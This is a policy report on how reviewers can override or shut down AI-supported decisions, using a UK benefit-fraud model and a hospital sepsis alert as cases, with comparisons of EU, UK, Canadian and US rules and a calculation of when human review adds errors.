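# Human override and emergency shutdown of AI-supported decisions in public bodies and hospitals

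## Where people can stop an AI-supported decision

An AI-supported decision is a decision about a person that an institution makes with the help of an AI system's output, which may be a score, recommendation, alert or draft. Welfare agencies use such systems to select claims for checking, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use them to read scans and to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse. The systems make errors, which institutions rely largely on their own staff to catch. The reviewer is the official or clinician who sees the output and may accept or replace it.

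Staff have three main ways to step in. In case review, a person checks a single output before it takes effect, which many writers call having a "human in the loop". In an override, a reviewer replaces the output in one case with a different decision. In an emergency deactivation, staff stop a system's outputs for all cases, or for a whole class of them, because of suspected harm. Two systems in live use, one in a British government department and one in a Californian hospital group, show where staff can use these controls.

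### A request for a benefit advance

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment may ask for an advance on it. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office, which audits central government. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, describes the steps in this process.

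The model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is high, the request goes to a DWP employee before DWP pays any money. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. This review is the first point at which a person can stop a wrong output. An employee who approves a flagged request overrides the model without knowing it, because DWP withholds the risk score, does not disclose that a model made the referral, and mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias.

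Other requests never reach an employee. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), a fairness assessment, compares flagged requests with those "that are approved automatically", for which claimants receive the advance a median of one day sooner. DWP calls human decision its "ultimate safeguard", and an employee does decide every refusal that starts with the model. But no employee reviews a fraudulent request that the model misses unless another fraud check or the control group picks it up.

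A claimant whom DWP turns down can submit a new request or appeal. Appeals follow the ordinary process, which has no steps specific to the model, and depend on claimants knowing that there is a decision to challenge. The charity Child Poverty Action Group found in *You reap what you code* (2023) that design choices in the Universal Credit online account keep claimants from understanding decisions and their appeal rights. These faults are in the benefit's ordinary software, not the machine-learning model, but they make the same appeals harder to use. Claimants are also unlikely to learn from the employee that a model prompted the check, because the employee does not know.

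The last point at which people can intervene is a review months after the decisions. For 2024–25, DWP's analysts found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees refused referred requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. The model also referred some age groups more often than the comparison group, but those referrals were less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. Outside auditors are even further removed from individual decisions. In NAO's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26*, the auditor qualified his opinion because of the level of fraud and error in benefit spending other than the State Pension, but that finding does not reopen any individual claim.

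### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model that two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health switched on in December 2022. Before then, a team of physicians monitored its outputs in a "silent mode" trial and had the algorithm adjusted, so people could correct the system before it affected any patient's care.

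Every hour the software collects vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data from the patient's record and calculates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. It marks unfamiliar data as indeterminate. The team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, but in earlier work only about one alert in five at that setting was correct, so the hospital assigned nurses to sort the alerts. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose risk is above the threshold, an alert appears with the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify the physician immediately. Nurses chose to notify the physician in about 55% of cases and closed about 6% of alerts without an answer.

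The physician is the next person who can stop an error, because the nurse's answer does not itself start treatment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, similarly concludes that, across the field, the benefit of an alert depends on who receives it and on whether clinicians confirm it and act.

The answer also blocks further alerts for that patient, for 8 hours if it is "No infection suspected" and for 12 hours if it is either of the other two. This muting spares nurses repeated interruptions, but it can hide a patient's deterioration. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a simulation of muting with a different product, the Epic Sepsis Model. The model's ability to separate patients with and without sepsis fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, because early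 false alarms suppressed the later alerts that mattered.

The hospital chain has no real counterpart to a benefits appeal, because a patient with sepsis cannot wait for one. Staff correct a mistaken dismissal by reassessing the patient. But audit comes sooner than at DWP. The San Diego team tracks the input data on a dashboard, checks the model's accuracy every two weeks and has set in advance the level at which it will retrain the model.

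### One case or every case

Case review and override apply to one claimant or patient at a time. When a DWP employee approves a wrongly flagged request, the model still flags the next one like it, and a reviewer has to catch the error again.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused all alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. One possible cause was dataset shift, a change in a system's cases that makes its past performance a poor guide to its current performance.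 But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so part of the increase may have been warranted. The university acted on suspicion, and the pause stopped any correct alerts along with the false ones, whereas an override affects only one alert.

DWP's retraining shows that there are steps in between. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that connects them. It separates the task (the AI system, its users and their organisation) from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs. In systemic oversight, people study many cases and change the system or the way staff use it. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts. People in every layer repeat the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and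 intervening.

In their invented example, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist notices a wrong result, judges it a danger to the patient, overrides it and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of such errors. A governance committee then restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The steps after the override depend on others learning of the error, because an override recorded only in one patient's file protects only that patient.

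### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

The phrase "human in the loop" is a poor guide to what a reviewer can do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where human feedback trains the model. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues more bluntly that placing a human "in, on or even next to" the loop explains little about who controls what.

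Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a test based on cause and effect. If the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, the person is "in the loop". If the process runs by itself and the person can interrupt or change it, the person is "on the loop". By this test, the DWP employee is in the loop for flagged requests. In San Diego, the answer depends on the decision, because alerts appear without anyone's consent but antibiotics require a clinician's order.

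Some systems only advise, while others act unless someone stops them. The difference matters when nobody responds. Suppose software proposes to suspend a benefit. Under an approval requirement, the payment continues until an official agrees to suspend it. With a veto window, the payment stops unless an official objects in time, so it can stop because the official is ill, overloaded or inattentive. Inaction is not always the safe default, however, because an unanswered sepsis alert leaves a patient untreated.

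Having a person approve every decision gives the most control in theory, but it is slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions, and that monitoring for exceptions relies on attention that fades. The book recommends combining the two according to the stakes, with individual approval for high-value decisions and those affecting vulnerable people. Baum and Laux add that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is not overseeing the decisions, even though each one still needs their approval. They also see a conflict when one person both runs a process and supervises it, and they recommend a second, independent overseer at a higher level.

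A tool meant only to advise staff can also end up making the decision in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The supervisor advises treating a system as automated wherever staff rely on it heavily.

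### What an intervention needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person can change the system or its effects (causal power), knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it (epistemic access), can choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and wants to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). These conditions can be used as a checklist, but they have no numerical thresholds because the argument is conceptual and what counts as "enough" varies with the setting.

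In an office or on a ward, a reviewer with causal power needs both the authority to change the outcome and a technical means of doing so. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to work, such as a stop button that does nothing or reviewer actions that the workplace disregards by default. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with a statistical formula (not a machine-learning system). EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the formula.

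Epistemic access depends mainly on information, but more information is not always better. Hiding the score from DWP's employees protects their independent judgement, because people who see a high risk score tend to notice the facts that fit it, but it also deprives them of whatever the model had detected. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant signs are available, whether the reviewer notices them, and whether the reviewer interprets them correctly. The San Diego alert can fail on availability, because it appears only when a nurse opens the chart.

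Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes their conditions easier to meet, not as a separate condition. An experienced physician, for example, is more likely to see that a diagnosis is wrong. Having enough time helps in a similar way. A rushed reviewer can find out less, and if the chance to override lasts only a split second, the reviewer also loses causal power. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. The task was simulated and involved only four small groups. The San Diego nurses, by contrast, each received fewer than two alerts per month.

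Self-control and fitting intentions are easier to overlook. Monotonous monitoring makes even a skilled reviewer's attention drift. A reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. Sterz and colleagues note that their first three conditions are also those of moral responsibility. An institution therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer if it gave them no working control or no way to know that something was wrong.

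### Two ways a reviewer can fail

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by replacing a correct one. A DWP employee accepts a wrong output by refusing an honest claimant whom the model flagged, and a nurse does so by escalating a false alarm. The employee replaces a correct output by paying a fraudster whom the model flagged, and the nurse does so by dismissing a true alarm. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output or to overlook problems the system fails to flag, makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong outputs. Distrust of the system or overconfidence in their own judgement makes them more likely to replace correct ones. Reviewers' detection rate is the share of wrong outputs they reverse, and their false override rate is the share of correct outputs they replace.

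Measuring either rate requires some knowledge of the right answer that is independent of the reviewer, and institutions often lack it. DWP's fairness assessment counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses the advance, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant counts as a success for the model. The control group offers partial reassurance. Employees cannot tell its requests from the flagged ones, and DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, so refusals seem to depend on something in the files and not just on the referral itself. The comparison cannot show how many refusals were wrong.

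## What laws and official guidance require

The European Union has the most detailed law on human review of AI-supported decisions, but its main duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Shorter rules in Britain, Canada and the United States already bind some agencies, insurers and software makers. Most of these rules call for a reviewer with the authority to disagree with an output. None sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch, so an institution can comply without knowing how many its reviewers catch.

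### Review under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits and some assessments of reoffending risk. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

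The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its outputs correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article limits a reviewer's caseload or sets a minimum time per case, although "necessary support" could arguably include time.

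These duties would be hard to reconcile with a system like DWP's fraud model if an EU agency ran it. DWP hides the model's involvement from its employees, but Article 14 is written for reviewers who know they are looking at an AI system's output. The agency might reply that the article requires reviewers to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. An inspector who finds a warning in the manual still can't check whether a tired reviewer remembered it. The number of scans a radiologist reads in a shift isterms of work set by the hospital, not the software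 supplier. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring only awareness.

The article does not define "effectively". Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a system is, but the Act does not require a matching figure for the reviewer and the system together. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways to fill this gap. With a checklist, an inspector can quickly confirm that an override button and a training course exist, but may pass a review process that does not work. An experiment with real reviewers can show whether they catch errors, but it costs more and its result may not hold in another office.

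EDPS takes the stricter view that oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, but its paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises deployers to show a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the triggers for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It does not consider an organisational chart enough. Most of the evidence IAPP recommends would prove that a control exists without showing that reviewers use it well.

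### Logs, stopping and explanations

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help providers and deployers identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article does not expressly require a record of who reviewed an output, what that person did or why. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, the log must identify the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

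*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logging only system events is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which do not appear in a list of inputs, outputs and errors. No court has adopted this reading of Article 12.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles also require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer, and other laws may change the minimum. An agency that always deleted its logs after six months could struggle to reconstruct a decision that a claimant challenged a year later.

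Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Neither article defines a "safe state" or requires the deployer to rehearse a stop or have a fallback procedure for doing the work while the system is off.

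Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them. Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers a refused benefit, but not a diagnosis made with software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 86 does not entitle the person to a new decision.

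### Postponed dates and unfinished guidance

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the original deadlines as August 2026 and August 2027 and reports that the core requirements are unchanged.

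A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older tool outside these duties for as long as the tool's design does not change significantly.

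The rules for medical devices may also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety law already provides equal or better protection. In those areas, it may limit particular AI Act duties, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

The Omnibus postponed the section that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, so it is unclear how a claimant could use that right before December 2027. The AI literacy duty already applies and requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus adds that they need not guarantee any individual's level of understanding.

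The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. Separate guidelines on the requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers are to follow. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final classification text.

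Technical standards could give "effective" oversight a more precise meaning. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting such a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

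The European Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standard is ready. The law firm William Fry considers the delay defensible because the EU does not yet have the means to enforce the rules.

### When a reviewer's role is only nominal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Because the right covers only "solely" automated decisions, an institution can avoid it by adding a human reviewer, and so has a reason to add one who does very little. European data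 protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used statistical methods to estimate whether people would repay their debts, and supplied the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. If that were accepted, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe her an explanation of an automated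 decision and the lender would usually not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency that buys risk scores from an outside supplier. But the court did not specify how much reliance on a score is too much. A very low override rate does not by itself show that reviewers rely too heavily on the scores, because reviewers who check every case carefully will also override few of them if the system is accurate.

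Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows solely automated decisions in more cases than before, as long as people can obtain information, make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

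The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. It sets out these expectations in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

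The ICO's audit framework for AI comes closest to requiring proof that human reviewers catch the system's errors. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree with the system when they should. The ICO offers this planted-error test as an option, not a legal requirement.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable.

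The Canadian questionnaire also asks whether staff can override the system and whether the department logs overrides. A "yes" counts towards the department's mitigation score. The department can earn that credit without using the log to check whether the overrides were correct.

In the United States, the main rule for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them in use. They must also train operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by a decision should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate.

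Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using any non-compliant system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum requires evidence about the system but sets no measure of how often reviewers correct it.

*Health AI at a crossroads*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, explains that no single federal AI statute governs healthcare, so hospitals face rules from several agencies and a growing body of state law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

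In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single specific output or when clinicians have little time. The FDA relaxed its position on single outputs in a January 2026 revision, and does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software must enable clinicians to review the basis for each recommendation, but the manufacturer does not have to show that they actually do so.

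States have concentrated on health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make decisions about medical necessity, and insurers must periodically review how the tool performs. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source. The final text does not mention AI, so it also covers rule-based software and advice from colleagues. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review.

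Other states regulate their own agencies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, credits Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana with stronger rules that include inventories of systems, impact assessments and human review. But he warns that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgement just because one is present. He proposes that agencies test whether staff can still detect errors after repeated exposure to a system, and monitor for over-reliance after deployment.

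### Do oversight mandates legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared their assumptions with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies expect.

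Green therefore argues that the policies are harmful as well as ineffective. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it, then cite that person as the safeguard. If the safeguard fails, blame tends to fall on the frontline reviewer rather than on the officials who chose the tool or the company that built it. The promise of review also makes it easier to avoid asking whether an algorithm should be used in the decision at all.

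Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies several roles for a human reviewer besides catching errors, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it and treating the affected person with dignity. A benefits officer who rarely detects a wrong score might still give a claimant a hearing. But these other roles support a legal requirement for human review only if the law states which role the reviewer has. They do not justify a law that presents the officer as protection against wrong scores.

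In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, so he proposes institutions that do not depend on trusting any one overseer. His principles include collective decisions, periodic mandates, transparency and accountability. Green similarly calls for institutional safeguards, but would demand evidence before an agency may use the system.

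Green's criticism applies most strongly to GDPR Article 22, because adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the rule. It applies less strongly to the AI Act, because a high-risk system with a reviewer is still high-risk and must meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. But a deployer can meet the wording of the Act's Articles 14 and 26 without the evidence Green wants, and this is also true of the other rules below.

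| Rule | Reviewer | Log | Stopping the system | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Competent, trained, able to override | Automatic; kept at least six months | "Stop" function; duty to suspend on suspected risk | "Effective" oversight, with no set measure |
| GDPR Article 22 and *SCHUFA* | Real influence on the decision | No specific rule | No specific rule | No set test; strong reliance on a score can count as automation |
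| UK Act of 2025 and ICO guidance | "Meaningful" involvement | Evidence of genuine assessment | No specific rule | ICO suggests planted errors; optional |
| Canada's directive | Makes the final decision at the two upper levels | Questionnaire asks about override logs | Contingency plan at the two upper levels | No detection rate |
| OMB M-25-21 | Trained staff; suitable oversight | No set contents for review logs | Fail-safe where practicable; end non-compliant use | Tests of the system, no detection rate |
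| FDA exemption for advisory software | Clinician can check the basis of the advice | No specific rule | No specific rule | None for clinicians' performance |
| Arizona HB 2175 and California SB 1120 | Medical director (Arizona) or qualified clinician (California) decides | No set contents for review logs | No specific rule | California requires reviews of the tool; neither sets a detection rate |

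## When human review lowers the error rate and when it raises it

Human review can add errors as well as remove them, although rules that require it are generally based on the assumption that it removes them. For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger.

### The error rate after review

Call the share of outputs that are wrong e, the reviewer's detection rate d and the false override rate f. A final decision can be wrong because the system erred and the reviewer let the output stand, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases. It can also be wrong because the system was right and the reviewer replaced the output, which happens in (1 − e)f of all cases. The error rate after review is the sum of the two:

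e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is e. Review lowers it only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. The formula is exact only for yes-or-no decisions, where replacing a wrong answer always gives the right one. A doctor choosing among several diagnoses may replace one wrong output with another, so the formula overstates how much review helps.

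Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewer A has a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 1%. A corrects 200 of the 500 wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 95 of the 9,500 correct ones. After these 295 overrides, 395 outputs are wrong, so review has reduced the number of errors by about a fifth.

Reviewer B also overrides 295 outputs but picks them at random. Only about 15 are wrong and the other 280 are correct, so B ends with about 766 errors. Both reviewers have an override rate of 2.95%, so an institution that tracks only that rate cannot tell them apart.

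If reviewers detect 40% of the system's errors, they catch 200, so the break-even false override rate is about 2.1% of the 9,500 correct decisions. Above that rate, the institution would make fewer errors by following the system every time. A planted-error test can show whether its reviewers are above or below the break-even rate. Bail courts have more difficulty measuring this because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

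### Why accurate systems are harder to improve

As a system becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. The table shows the results when reviewer A, with the same two rates, checks systems of different accuracy.

| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors A corrects | Errors A adds | Errors after review | Break-even false override rate |
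|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 80 | 1,280 | 10% |
| 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who lowers the error rate of the weaker systems raises that of the best one. For A, review starts to add more errors than it removes when the system's own error rate falls below about 2.4%. A hospital could reach that point by upgrading its software and keeping the same review process.

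In practice, A's rates might change. If a better system makes only subtle errors, the detection rate could fall as well. An institution also can't assume that people will catch large errors. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes their experiment in which 292 students predicted other people's maths test results with the help of estimates from a statistical model or from other people. Students who could adjust the estimates made them less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error. The students had only short profiles to work from, so a caseworker with a full file might do better.

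### When one error costs more than the other

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. To weight them by harm instead, let L be the harm from leaving a wrong output in place and R the harm from replacing a correct one. Review is then worthwhile only if e·d·L is greater than (1 − e)·f·R.

The two costs depend on what the system recommended. If it raises an alarm, L is the cost of a false alarm and R is the cost of missing a real case. If it raises no alarm, the two costs are swapped. An institution should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of output.

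One in five of the San Diego sepsis alerts was correct, so 100 alerts would include about 80 false ones. A nurse who dismissed every alert would make 20 errors, compared with 80 for a nurse who escalated every alert. But suppose a missed case of sepsis is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. Dismissing everything then causes 400 units of harm, compared with 80 for escalating everything. A nurse who correctly dismisses 40% of the false alarms can dismiss at most 8% of the true ones without causing more harm than escalating everything. For a single alert, the nurse should be more than 95% sure that it is false before dismissing it.

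The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, but real workplaces have similar imbalances. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* notes that in pharmacies that use software to recognise pills, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) uses the harm from each type of error to decide when a system should make a recommendation. Its algorithm makes none unless people err so often unaided that recommending the opposite of their choice can only help.

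Human review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a financial brief in which checking one figure takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. In that example, checking every line saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are defective. The paper tested its predictions on an AI model that checked AI drafts, not on people. The 4.5% threshold also leaves out the errors that a careless checker would add.

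### Seeing errors and being willing to object

A reviewer may catch a high share of errors because they are good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or just because they object to many outputs. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They use "sensitivity" for the ability to detect errors and "response bias" for the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives.

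In this theory, each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who overrides it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more wrong outputs but also overrides more correct ones. Only better sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, can raise the detection rate without raising the false override rate.

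*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the usual formulas for sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ (distinct from the detection rate d), is Z(H) − Z(F). The threshold, or criterion, is −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]. For a reviewer looking for wrong outputs, H is the detection rate and F is the false override rate. Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Reviewer A's sensitivity is about 2.1. Reviewer B's is zero because B's choices are unrelated to whether an output is wrong.

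Suppose a manager tells A to challenge the system more often. If A's sensitivity stays the same and the false override rate rises to 5%, the detection rate rises from 40% to about 67%, but total errors rise from 395 to about 642, which is more than with no review. The change would be worthwhile only if leaving a wrong output did nearly three times as much harm as replacing a correct one. If the two do equal harm, A's threshold is already close to the best one, and A needs better information, more time or more skill to improve much.

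Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs. Someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell whether an objection was a correct detection or a false alarm.

Benk and Miller's experiment shows that the way a system presents its help can change how much evidence people need to say yes, even when their overall accuracy hardly changes. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and this shift was no smaller among those who knew more about the task. In a fraud office, a similar shift could mean more false accusations and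 fewer missed frauds, with the same total number of errors. However, the participants were solving word puzzles, and the researchers did not measure whether they noticed the AI's errors.

There is some evidence that reviewers can detect errors in live use. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff at a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. But reviewers who do better than random still lower the error rate only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

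Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AI advice* how people can be less accurate than the AI that advises them. They reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right and people's own answer differed, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When their own answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

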